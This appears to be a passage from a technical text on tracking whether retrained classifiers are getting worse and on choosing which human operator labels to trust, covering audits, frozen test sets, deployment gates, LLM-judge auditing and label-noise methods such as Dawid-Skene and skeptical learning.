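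Ordinary drift detectors show that the data have changed, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to detect changes caused by predictions. The method divides the range of one feature into blocks, assigns each block a class regardless of the evidence, and swaps the classes at regular intervals. It then tests whether a class becomes more or less common after the system predicts it than after the system predicts another. In simulations, the method worked better with longer intervals and stronger effects. When there was no effect, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance level of 1%. It also requires arbitrary predictions for some real items, which a hospital could hardly accept, and it can't detect corrupted labels that leave the incoming items unchanged.

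A company can separate the causes more directly if it still has its original model and has careful labels for some old cases and some new ones. The accuracies here are invented.

| | Original model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the first week | 92% | 88% |
| Cases from the latest week | 85% | 87% |

The original model hasn't changed, so it fell from 92% to 85% because the cases changed. The first week's cases are fixed, so the current model's 4-point deficit on them comes from retraining. The cause could be bad labels, or only that the company dropped old data that no longer mattered. To find out which, the company could carefully relabel a sample of its recent training data and train two models on that sample, one with the original labels and one with the new ones. Any consistent difference between the models is due to the labels.

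In this example the current model is still the better choice, because it leads by 2 points on the latest cases. The earlier calculation allows a similar comparison over time. Suppose that changes in the listings raise the error rate of a model that is never retrained by one point per round, and that retraining removes this effect completely. After five rounds, the unretrained model's error rate on accepted cases would have risen from 2.5% to 7.5%. In the stable case, the loop would have raised the retrained model's rate to 6.6% by then, and it would hardly rise any further, so retraining would be worthwhile from the fifth round on. In the worsening case, the retrained model's error rate would always stay above the unretrained model's.

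## How to tell whether the classifier is getting worse

To choose between a retrained classifier and the old one, a company has to know how often each is wrong. Several figures from its review queue can mislead it about this, because each can improve while the classifier gets worse, or the reverse.

### Figures from the review queue

The most obvious measure, how often operators confirm the predictions, can rise even when the classifier hasn't changed. In the running example, operators who judged for themselves confirmed 64% of predictions, while anchored operators confirmed 82%. If a team drifts from independent judgment to anchoring over a year, the classifier's measured accuracy rises by 18 percentage points and its correction rate halves, from 36% to 18%.

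Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation on their conversation excerpts. GPT-4's average F1 was about 0.47 against tags from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The same change raised the F1 of another language model, Llama, from about 0.44 to 0.79. Some of the assisted tags may have been better than the unassisted ones, but we can't tell how many from the higher scores.

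The correction rate also depends on who is working. Fewer than half of the participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions task answered the survey about their attitudes toward AI. Those who skipped it left about as many errors uncorrected as the participants who liked AI most. A change of staff could therefore shift a company's correction rate even if the model stayed the same.

Even if operators make no mistakes, the correction rate can be misleading, because retraining changes which cases are sent to them. Suppose the new model becomes confident, and right, about 800 of the 2,000 routed cases, including 100 that the old model got wrong. The other 1,200 are still sent to operators, and the new model is wrong about 500 of them. The correction rate rises from 30% to 42%, even though the classifier's weekly errors fall from 800 to 700.

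None of these figures covers the 8,000 accepted cases, where errors could rise from 200 to 400 a week without any change in the queue.

### Averages that hide a decline

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, showed how much one can miss by looking only at an average. They trained a network on a small, clean dataset to recognise 62 printed and handwritten characters, then retrained it on five times as much data. In the larger set, they had swapped 25% of the labels between "i" and "l" and between "o" and "0", as careless labellers might.

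| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All characters | 64% | 77% |
| Digit 0 | 89% | 10% |
| Lower-case l | 77% | 17% |
| Capital Z | 79% | 21% |

A team that looked only at the first row would deploy the new model. A fraud filter that used this model to spot fake company names such as "G00gle" would miss nearly all of them. The model also got worse at recognising the capital Z, although nobody had changed that letter's labels, so checking only the classes with known labelling problems isn't enough.

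Checking accuracy on each class can also miss a decline. In a second test, Srivastava and colleagues flipped labels only on film reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they flipped between 40% and 47% of those labels, the retrained model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on reviews containing "comedy".

A classifier can improve overall while getting worse for a group that nobody thought to track. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of being admitted to hospital. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that also used laboratory results, which only some patients had. With the update, the 20% of visits ranked highest included 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% under ordinary retraining. Among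 admitted patients without laboratory results, the proportion included fell from 18.8% to 4.2% (and from 22.6% to 4.9% at a second hospital). Giving untested patients their former share of the top 20% brought that proportion back to 18.7% and left the overall figure at 38.1%, but a team would have to notice the drop before it could make this correction.

This update added a new kind of input and did not involve operator labels. For a review loop, the closest equivalent is probably to split the results by whether cases resemble the ones operators usually see. *Emerging algorithmic bias* splits results more conventionally, by race and sex, in its quarterly tracking of surgical risk models at US veterans' hospitals.

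### A test set that operators never see

A frozen test set is a carefully labelled set of cases that the company uses to compare successive models and never trains on. In *A method for rapid machine learning development*, Bull, Honan and colleagues (2023) kept one while doctors trained a classifier to find strokes in the text of Australian death certificates. Two medical experts labelled the test cases independently and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a third expert. The test set stayed the same throughout, and the software hid it from the doctors who were labelling training data. Those doctors could sort predictions by confidence, search for similar mistakes and retrain the model by pressing a button, so if they had seen the test cases, they could easily have trained the model on them.

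After the classifier was trained, two experts labelled a fresh validation set without seeing its predictions. Accuracy was 94.7%, and it was 92.4% on a second task, sorting medical evacuations into five specialties.

The fresh set contained 50 certificates from each predicted class: ischaemic stroke, haemorrhagic stroke and no stroke. Sampling equally from each class is a sensible way to check rare classes, but it makes the 94.7% an average of three equally weighted classes, not the share of all certificates that the model gets right. The model was right on 43 of the 50 certificates it labelled haemorrhagic and on all 50 it labelled "no stroke". By the same calculation as for the 24 clean checks earlier, 50 correct out of 50 is compatible with an error rate as high as 5.8%. If the model labelled 30,000 certificates "no stroke", it could have missed about 1,700 strokes.

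Measured accuracy depends on the reference labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 51 people assessed 50 medical images with and without AI. Against the dataset's original labels, their accuracy was 60.4% alone and 65.3% with AI. Against an independent radiologist standard, limited to the 27 unambiguous images, it was 78.4% and 80.8%. The apparent benefit of AI therefore halved in plain accuracy, from 4.9 points to 2.4, but it was 4.6 points in balanced accuracy, which allows for the uneven classes among those 27 images.

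### How large an audit has to be

A frozen set shows how models compare on old cases. To find out how often the current model is wrong on current accepted cases, the company needs a random audit. Suppose it wants to notice if the error rate rises from $p_0$ = 2.5% to $p_1$ = 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of random accepted cases it has to check is

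$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants come from the normal distribution, 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Here the two terms on top are 0.257 and 0.165, so

$$n = \left(\frac{0.422}{0.015}\right)^2 \approx 790$$

In 790 cases, the auditors would expect about 20 errors at the old rate and 32 at the new one, and the alarm would go off at about 27. Checking all 790 in one week would add 40% to the operators' workload. Spreading them over four weeks would add only 10%, but the company would learn of the rise up to a month late. Detecting a larger rise takes fewer cases, about 310 if the error rate doubles to 5%.

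The formula treats 2.5% as known. If that figure also comes from an audit, the company is comparing two estimates and needs about 1,730 cases in each audit.

It also assumes that auditors make no mistakes, which matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor judges 2% of predictions wrongly, in either direction. The audit then reports an error rate of

$$2\% + 0.96\,p$$

where p is the true rate. At 2.5%, the audit finds 4.4%, and the company concludes that the classifier has declined when it hasn't. Even if the company knows about the 2% and allows for it, it needs nearly 1,400 cases instead of 790.

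Blind double labelling largely solves this. Two auditors label each case without seeing the prediction or each other's answer, and a third decides when they differ. If there are two classes and each auditor errs independently 2% of the time, about 0.1% of the final labels will be wrong. The method will not catch errors that auditors make because they misread the definitions in the same way, even if their kappa is high.

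### A gate for retrained models

SIFT, the self-training document classifier that Răduță and colleagues describe, uses a frozen set to decide automatically whether to deploy a retrained model. A scheduler starts retraining when enough new labels have arrived, the model has reached a certain age or its average confidence has drifted. The new model has to pass two checks:

1. The owner lists critical classes, such as "non-disclosure agreement". If the new model's F1 on any of them is below the current model's, SIFT blocks it.
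2. Both models are scored on a frozen set that never enters the training data. If the new model does worse, either overall or on a critical class, SIFT blocks it.

A model that passes can go live without human approval, though the owner can also require that its accuracy has improved. A blocked model waits for a person to inspect it.

Răduță and colleagues tested the gate on a frozen set of 1,000 news articles, with "Business" as the critical class. They also trained one model on data in which they had deliberately mislabeled 60% of the Business articles.

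| | Accuracy | F1 on Business | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 66.1% | 0.609 | – |
| Retrained on labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 0.694 | Deployed |
| Retrained on labels from GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8% | 0.693 | Deployed |
| Retrained on corrupted labels | – | 0.345 | Blocked |

The gate got all three right, but these were easy decisions. Inconsistent operator labels are more likely to lower an F1 score by a point or two than to halve it. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the 1,000 articles. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about one point. The gate will pass about one in six new models that are truly one point worse than the current one, and it will block nearly half of those that are exactly as good. Răduță and colleagues also didn't test the gate over many rounds with changing data, the situation it is meant for.

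Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested a rule that accepts any update that improves the score on validation data. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. The share was 38–64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. One reason is that teams usually pick the best of several candidates, whose score is partly due to luck. Sunaryono's alternative picks the candidate on one part of the data, judges it on another, and accepts it only if even a pessimistic estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This lowered the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but it also rejected some small gains that were real.

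Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that it is dangerous to deploy any model for which tests detect no significant harm, because the test is easier to pass when there is less data. They simulated a model that had worsened by slightly more than the allowed amount on one of 32 groups, with 512 test examples per group. The "no significant harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials. A stricter rule, which required evidence that no group had worsened by more than the allowed amount, released it in 2.6%. But when they applied the stricter rule to real models that recognise digits, it rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy, because there was too little test data.

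### Checking the checkers

A company also needs to know whether the people and tools that measure performance are reliable. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta handles this for AI agents that answer customers' questions on behalf of businesses. Language models classify each conversation and label each failure as either the agent's mistake or the result of the business never supplying the necessary information.

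A human reviewer labels a sample of the conversations without seeing the judge's answer. If the reviewer and the judge agree, their label is final. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them. The results then go to whoever can fix the problem, which may be the reviewer who made an error, whoever wrote an unclear guideline, or the engineers who maintain the judge.

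Meta refreshes its reference sets with the settled cases and uses these sets to test reviewers and assign them to tasks. It also mixes cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work without telling them. It tests new versions of the judge on a separate, static set that experts have checked.

The main measure is the net detection rate, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If p is the true share of conversations with some defect, the share that the judge reports is on average

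$$\text{FPR} + \text{NDR} \times p$$

The same relationship holds for the imperfect auditor above, whose net detection rate was 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If the net rate is 0.5, a report shows only half of any real change, and if it is zero, the report shows none of it.

| | Agent at fault | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
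| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| People working with the judge, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

When Meta first checked, the judge had been in use for over a year, and every measure of its individual parts looked acceptable. But it did no better than chance at deciding whether the agent was at fault, and the people working alongside it had been making up for its errors.

Auditing the reviewers also helped. Meta reassigned reviewers more than 70 times after tests on the reference sets. On one product, an investigation raised the share of knowledge gaps that reviewers found from 24% to 81%. Luo and Gao caution that these are observations from one company and that guidelines, judges, training and audit samples all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

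They also report that the gains levelled off and that the human reviewers' labels eventually stopped differing from the audit's reference labels, so the audit no longer provided any information about the reviewers. Luo and Gao treat this as a failure of measurement rather than perfect performance, because a reference that always matches the labels it is supposed to check can't reveal their errors.

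### When the frozen set gets old

Frozen sets become outdated when the labelling rules change or new kinds of items appear, like the leopards in the Mozambican park. Testing on a set without leopards won't show that a new model misses them. At TikTok, a classifier that follows this month's guidelines would lose points on a set labelled under last spring's.

Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, even if nothing in the world changes. In the certification study, Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 slightly harmful models using the same test data. The search released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% with one. A team that keeps adjusting a blocked model until it passes is running the same kind of search.

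The company therefore has to renew the set, and the cheapest source is the review queue. Using the queue brings operators' errors into the test. Suppose the company replaces 200 of its 1,000 frozen items with recent routed cases, and 30 of these have a wrong label because all the operators misread the same rule. A model that has learned the misreading will score three percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that applies the rule correctly. The gate will then select the worse model, and it will do this more reliably when the operators are more consistent.

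A safer way to renew the reference set is to draw new items at random from all traffic, including accepted cases, and have people label them without seeing the model's output. Meta's process only partly does this, because the reviewers who settle disagreements see the judge's reasoning, which may bias them towards its answer. Meta's static set helps prevent the reference labels from gradually shifting towards the judge's.

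Each time the company renews the test set, it can also mix in some old items and have the auditors relabel them blind. If the new labels often differ from the old ones, the standard has shifted, and scores from before and after the renewal aren't comparable. Scoring the same version of the model on both sets shows how much harder or easier the new one is.

### Comparing one version with the next

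A retrained model can have the same accuracy as its predecessor and still disagree with it on many items. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied this with data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar in a week. The researchers split each of four datasets into six periods and retrained the models in several ways after each period.

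| Retraining | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| All past data | 0.65 | 0.07 |

These figures come from the comparison by sex. Arbitrariness is higher when models trained on different resamples of the same data disagree more. Retraining on only the latest period was no better on average than not retraining, and its performance fluctuated more.

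Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Flips were more common for older children, girls and patients from poorer households, and the overall AUC often didn't reflect this. The classifier's AUC was low, at 0.65, so many predictions were presumably near the decision threshold, and a stronger classifier might have fewer flips.

Flips matter because they include new mistakes. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and retraining flips 5% of the company's 10,000 weekly predictions and lowers the error rate by one percentage point. Of the 500 flips, 300 correct an old error and 200 introduce a new one. Customers who relied on those 200 answers will think the classifier has got worse.

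Srivastava and colleagues propose two measures for comparing a retrained model with the old one. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, and the second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the character experiment these were 89% and 71%, so the new model got 11% of the old one's correct answers wrong, and 29% of its errors were new. Some new errors are unavoidable. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, the second model got 5.5% of the first one's correct answers wrong. A team should measure this background rate before blaming new errors on its operators' labels.

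Labelling only the flips also reduces the number of labels needed to compare two models. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that an item on which both models give the same answer can't contribute to the difference in their accuracy, whatever its true label. If they disagree on 1% of items, the company knows without labelling anything that their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. If they disagree on 400 of a week's 10,000 items, labelling those 400 shows which model did better that week. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 16 of them. In Balachandran's tests, labelling only disagreements took a median of 327 labels to reach a conclusion, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

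However, this method does not detect errors that both models make, which a retraining loop tends to pass on to later versions. It also compares only consecutive versions. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass a one-point tolerance, but together they would lose five points. Sunaryono calls this slow decline bio-creep, a term from the regulation of medical devices. Comparing each new model with both the current one and a version from a year ago would catch it.

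### Drift that the predictions cause

All of these checks can show a decline without showing that the classifier's own predictions caused it. To test for this, Gower-Winter and colleagues proposed the experiment with regularly swapped classes described earlier. They also tested two standard drift detectors on the same simulated data. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, never detected the drift. In these simulations, the model's predictions made some items more common, which could lower the error rate. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data, detected all but the weakest effects when paired with a model that caused drift, but it couldn't identify the cause.

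Their method has other practical limits. It worked almost perfectly on loan and water-quality data to which they had added artificial feedback, but failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also has to run early, because once a model has pushed the data into a stable state, there is no drift left to detect. Detection weakened noticeably when an ordinary model that caused its own drift handled even a quarter of the items.

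If predictions change the outcomes themselves, the most direct check is to calculate no score for a random group of patients, as Liley and colleagues suggested. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines when withholding predictions in this way is justified.

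## Choosing which operator labels to train on

In the running example, operators label 2,000 routed cases a week and get 300 of them wrong, but the company doesn't know which 300. It can buy more labels, trust some operators more than others, ask operators to reconsider, or give doubtful labels less influence in training. These remedies all work best on errors that operators make independently of one another.

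### A second label or a new case

Suppose three operators label each case without seeing one another's answers, and each errs 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.061$$

The number of wrong labels falls from 300 a week to about 120. The company needs the third operator only when the first two disagree, which happens in 25.5% of cases, so it pays for about 4,500 labels a week rather than 6,000.

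The calculation fails if operators share a misreading. Suppose they all get the same 5% of cases wrong because they misread the rule about renamed restaurants, and independent errors bring each operator's total to 15%. A majority of three is then wrong on 7.9% of cases, and adding voters cannot bring that below 5%. The vote on the misread cases is unanimous, so nothing marks them as doubtful. Voting removes most of the scattered errors, which tend to cancel out in training anyway, but leaves the shared errors, which the next model will learn. Voting also raises the error rate where each operator is more likely to be wrong than right. If each independently errs on 60% of some type of case, a majority of three errs on 65%.

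For training alone, a new case is often the better purchase. By the earlier rule of thumb for random errors, 2,000 single labels with 15% errors are worth about 980 perfect ones. If the company spends the same 2,000 labels on majority votes, it can cover only about 890 cases, and the results are worth about 685 perfect labels. (Voting has a second benefit in a review queue, because the operators' answers also go to customers.)

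Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*. They prove that, for a fixed budget and two classes, labeling each item once is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, labeling once was also best with much less accurate workers, but only with their training method, which estimates how reliable each worker is. With an older method, accuracy improved with more labels per image, from one up to five.

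These comparisons give every item the same number of labels. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, choose case by case. Their method gives each case a score and buys the next labels for the cases with the lowest scores. For a case that already has labels, the score is a weighted average of three things:

- the classifier's probability for the current best label,
- the probability of that label implied by each operator's answer,
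- 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

A case without labels has only the first and last of these terms, and the classifier's top class is used as the best label. The 1/K term lowers the score most when a case has few labels, so the method doesn't keep requesting labels for a case on which many people have already disagreed. An operator's weight depends on how often they agree with other operators, and the classifier's weight depends on how often it agrees with the consensus.

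The following example uses two classes and equal weights, and assumes that a typical operator is right 85% of the time.

| Classifier's probability of "duplicate" | Operator's label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | None yet | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | Duplicate | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | Different | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | Different | 0.53 |

The method would first relabel the last case, where the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the operator's, and then label the new one. The predictions have to come from a copy of the model that hasn't trained on the case, because a model can memorise a wrong label. Goh and Mueller also recalibrate the scores in every round, since overconfident scores would keep leading the method to the wrong cases.

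They compared this with labelling only new examples, on a task of predicting which way a robot should turn from its sensor readings. Allowing second labels was at least as good at every error rate they simulated, and they write that it "appears vital" above 20%. This is close to the 17.5% error rate at which the guarantee of Khetan and colleagues stops holding, though the two figures rest on different assumptions. ActiveLab also beat the other selection methods on photographs labelled by real people. It needs some cases with several labels and a record of which operator gave each label. It can't find a misreading that the operators and the classifier share, because all of its inputs then agree.

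### Asking the same person again

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) describes a method that also spends part of the labelling budget on old cases, but sends them back to the same annotator. A second classifier, trained on the features that the main network has learned, finds the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. At first, the method mostly selects cases close to this boundary for relabelling. In later rounds, it gives more weight to cases whose labels conflict with those of similar cases. The annotator can relabel each case up to three times.

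With 30% of labels wrong at random, the method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for relabelling random cases. However, it had corrected only 39% of the wrong labels by the later stage of training. It had corrected 20% on images of clothing and 17% on colour photographs of objects.

When the labelling errors followed a pattern, such as labelling a 7 as a 1, the method finished at 84.9%, barely ahead of ActiveLab at 83.7%. Both did far better than no relabelling, which finished at 70.1%.

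The benefit of a second label depends on whether it is wrong on the same cases as the first. Suppose an operator misreads a rule that covers 15% of cases. If she labels every case three times, the majority of her answers is still wrong on 15%. Three operators who each err on an unrelated 15% get only 6% wrong by majority vote. Forhad and Shi argue that asking one expert repeatedly is mathematically equivalent to asking several people, because a group's average error rate can equal one person's. The average error rates are equal in this example too, but the majority votes have different error rates.

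Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. Abercrombie and colleagues found that the workers they tested agreed with themselves somewhat more often than with one another, so a person's second answer is probably less independent than a colleague's. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* makes the opposite assumption to Forhad and Shi, that an annotator who mislabels an item will probably do so again. Asking the same operator again is a reasonable way to catch slips and tiredness, and is useful where only one expert is available, but it can't correct a mistaken belief.

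### Working out how each operator errs

A majority vote gives every operator the same say. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed weighing each answer by the kinds of mistake its author makes. They describe each operator by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. This is the matrix of the cautious operators from an earlier example:

| True class | Enters "duplicate" | Enters "different" |
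|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Different | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose Anna has this matrix, Ben errs 20% of the time in either direction, and half of all pairs are duplicates. If Anna enters "duplicate" and Ben enters "different", the probability of these answers is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for a true duplicate and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for a pair that isn't a duplicate. The probability that the pair is a duplicate is therefore 0.15/0.19, or 79%.

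If they enter the opposite answers, the two probabilities are 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 and 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so the chance of a duplicate is only 51%. A vote would be tied in both cases. Anna rarely uses "duplicate" wrongly but misses many duplicates, so her "duplicate" is strong evidence and her "different" is weak evidence.

In general, if $q_k$ is the share of cases in class k and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,z}$ is the probability that operator j enters z when the true class is k, then

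$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{labels}) \propto q_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,z_j}$$

The company doesn't know the matrices or the true classes at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each case's class.
2. Compare each operator's answers with these guesses to estimate a matrix for each operator.
3. Use the matrices and the formula to recalculate the probability of each class for every case.
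4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This method requires operators' identities and several labels per case. With one label per case, the majority label is whatever the operator entered, so every operator's estimated error rate is zero. The method also assumes that an operator's error rates are the same for easy and hard cases of a class, and that operators err independently among cases of the same true class. If most operators misread a rule in the same way, the first guess is wrong and those operators appear reliable. The only operator who follows the rule correctly is assigned high error rates, and later rounds give that operator's answers less weight.

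Khetan and colleagues avoid needing repeated labels by comparing each worker's labels with a model's predictions instead of a majority vote. They train a model on everyone's labels, use its predictions to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, and then retrain it with the labels weighted using those matrices. This can work if the model is more accurate than the individual workers and each worker has labeled enough items for a reliable estimate.

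They tested the method on labels that crowd workers had given to 35,000 photographs when a well-known image collection was being created. The task was to recognise which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contained.

| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues | 0.451 |
| Final reference labels | 0.512 |

The best method closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the reference labels. In a review queue, comparing operators with the model would also make an operator who confirms every prediction look reliable, a weakness shared by the trust scores of Lockhart and colleagues.

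### Sending hard cases to the best operators

Both of these methods assess labels after the company has paid for them. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* instead assigns each case to a single operator before any label is bought. It assumes that the risk of a wrong label rises with the classifier's entropy and falls with the operator's accuracy. The paper proves that the largest risk is lowest when the most accurate operator gets the most uncertain cases, up to their quota, the next most accurate operator gets the next most uncertain cases, and so on.

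The full method, OLAS, also skips any pairing of case and operator whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. If even the best operator is likely to get a case wrong, nobody labels it that week. A company that must answer its customers could still send such a case to an operator but leave the label out of training.

In some simulations, OLAS did much better than the alternatives. On a heart-disease dataset, its F1 was 0.778, and the next best was 0.404. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its estimated risk was 0.2 or more, and OLAS rejected pairings with a risk above 0.2. OLAS therefore received almost no wrong labels, unlike the other methods. The paper acknowledges that the two rules are not independent.

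A more realistic test used answers from 44 crowd workers who had sorted 700 music clips into ten genres, with an average accuracy of 73%. The workers had supplied fewer than a tenth of all possible answers, so a statistical model filled in missing ones when a method needed them.

| Choice of cases | Choice of workers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.650 |
| Most uncertain | Random | 0.671 |
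| Most uncertain | Best workers get the hardest cases | 0.690 |
| OLAS | OLAS | 0.682 |
| Most uncertain | All workers, majority vote | 0.577 |

Matching cases to workers added about two points, and the extra limit on risk added nothing. In a test on Ford's warranty claims, which fall into 36 categories, OLAS scored 0.103 and random choices scored 0.094. The difference between OLAS and majority voting was not statistically significant. The technicians in that test were simulated too.

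The company would need a set of cases with known answers to estimate each operator's accuracy. The music test used 140 such clips. The method also assumes that a case is hard for people whenever the classifier is uncertain, which isn't true of cases that are merely unfamiliar to the classifier. Because each case has only one label, the method can't correct the best operator's mistakes. If that operator reads a definition too narrowly, most of the training labels near the boundary will reflect that reading because of the assignment rule.

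### Challenging a label

A cheaper option than a second label for every case is to query only labels that look wrong. In skeptical learning, the system compares the operator's label with its own prediction and sometimes asks the operator to check. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, use a simple rule. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class and $\tilde y$ the class that the operator entered. The label is suspicious if

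$$P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\tilde y \mid x) \ge \tau$$

In the experiments, τ was 0.2. If the classifier gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.70 and the operator enters "different", the gap is 0.40 and the system asks the operator to check. If the probability is 0.55, the gap is 0.10 and the system adds the label to the training set without asking.

An earlier version, described in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020), challenges the operator at random, with a probability that depends on the model's estimates. It always accepts the operator's second answer. It was designed for phone assistants that ask their owners what they are doing, and assumes that the owners are cooperative and that most wrong answers come from momentary inattention.

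One weakness of these systems is that they check only new labels. A wrong label that enters the training set early, when the model's predictions are too uncertain for the system to flag any label, stays there. It can also make the system accept similar wrong labels later.

Teso and colleagues therefore show the operator the suspicious item alongside a counter-example, an old training item whose label supports the classifier's prediction. If the operator labels a renamed restaurant "duplicate" and the classifier predicts "different", the screen might show an earlier pair labelled "different". The operator can change either label or both.

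To choose the counter-example, the method estimates which old item most lowers the probability of the operator's label. For the new item $\tilde z$ and each old item $z_k$, it calculates

$$-\nabla \ell(\tilde z)^{\top} F^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_k)$$

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an item's loss with respect to the network's parameters, and the matrix F accounts for how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter. The value is high when training on the two items would change the parameters in opposite directions. The method searches only among old items whose label matches the current prediction, so the person can see why the system is showing that item.

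Teso and colleagues tested this method on five datasets after making 20% of the labels wrong at random, including in the starting set. The method corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than the alternatives, which included ordinary skeptical learning. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the alternatives, and only about 5% of its questions concerned a pair with no wrong label. Teso and colleagues suggest that systematic errors will need a method that shows whole groups of counter-examples, because correcting one label will hardly change a model that has learned from many similar wrong ones.

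### When the challenge is wrong

A challenge can also persuade an operator to give up a correct label. How often this happens depends partly on who is usually right when the operator and the classifier disagree. Assume two classes, a calibrated classifier with a confidence score of p, and an operator who errs independently with probability h. The classifier is right and the operator wrong with probability ph, and the reverse has probability (1 − p)(1 − h). The classifier is therefore more likely to be right only if

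$$p > 1 - h$$

If operators err 15% of the time, the classifier is more likely than the operator to be right in a disagreement only when its score exceeds 0.85. The company sends operators only cases that score below 0.80, so on these assumptions the operator is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree.

Operators and the classifier disagree on 720 of the 2,000 routed cases, and the operators are right on 510 of those. Suppose the system challenges all 720 labels, and the operators switch to the classifier's label in 60% of the 210 cases where they were wrong and 30% of the 510 where they were right. They correct 126 labels but replace 153 correct labels with wrong ones. The number of wrong labels rises from 300 to 327, and the number that repeat the classifier's mistakes rises from 90 to 243.

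*Help the machine to help you* (2025), a study of skeptical learning in everyday use, describes an older version of the method that used random forests. That model tended to be overconfident, so it could keep contradicting users no matter how reliable they had been. The next version uses Gaussian processes to overcome this problem.

Challenges are more useful once a retrained model has rescored old cases that it did not train on. If it gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.95 and the operator entered "different", the label has about a 77% chance of being wrong, on the same assumptions. But challenges fail if the model has learned a misreading that operators share, because it will then confidently challenge the one operator who applies the rule correctly. The counter-example protects that operator somewhat, because it may show that the old label is the wrong one. A simpler precaution is to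 send the case to a second operator without showing the prediction or the first label.

### Rechecking the most disputed labels

*FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) describes a tool that helps researchers find papers on a topic and uses disagreement with the model to choose which labels to recheck. A classifier suggests which paper to read next, and the researcher marks it relevant or irrelevant. After every 50 new labels, the tool returns the papers whose labels differ most from the current model's predictions. It concentrates on papers marked irrelevant, because researchers miss relevant papers much more often than they include irrelevant ones.

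Yu and Menzies simulated reviewers who recognised only 70% of the relevant papers in four literature searches where 0.8% to 2.6% of the papers were relevant. The table shows the share of relevant papers in the final list and the number of readings, including repeats.

| Search | No correction | Three reviewers, majority vote | Recheck disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahono | 69%, 1,640 readings | 75%, 3,193 | 88%, 2,531 |
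| Hall | 70%, 1,480 | 77%, 1,603 | 90%, 897 |
| Radjenović | 66%, 1,405 | 76%, 2,223 | 88%, 1,577 |
| Kitchenham | 69%, 660 | 73%, 1,208 | 81%, 975 |

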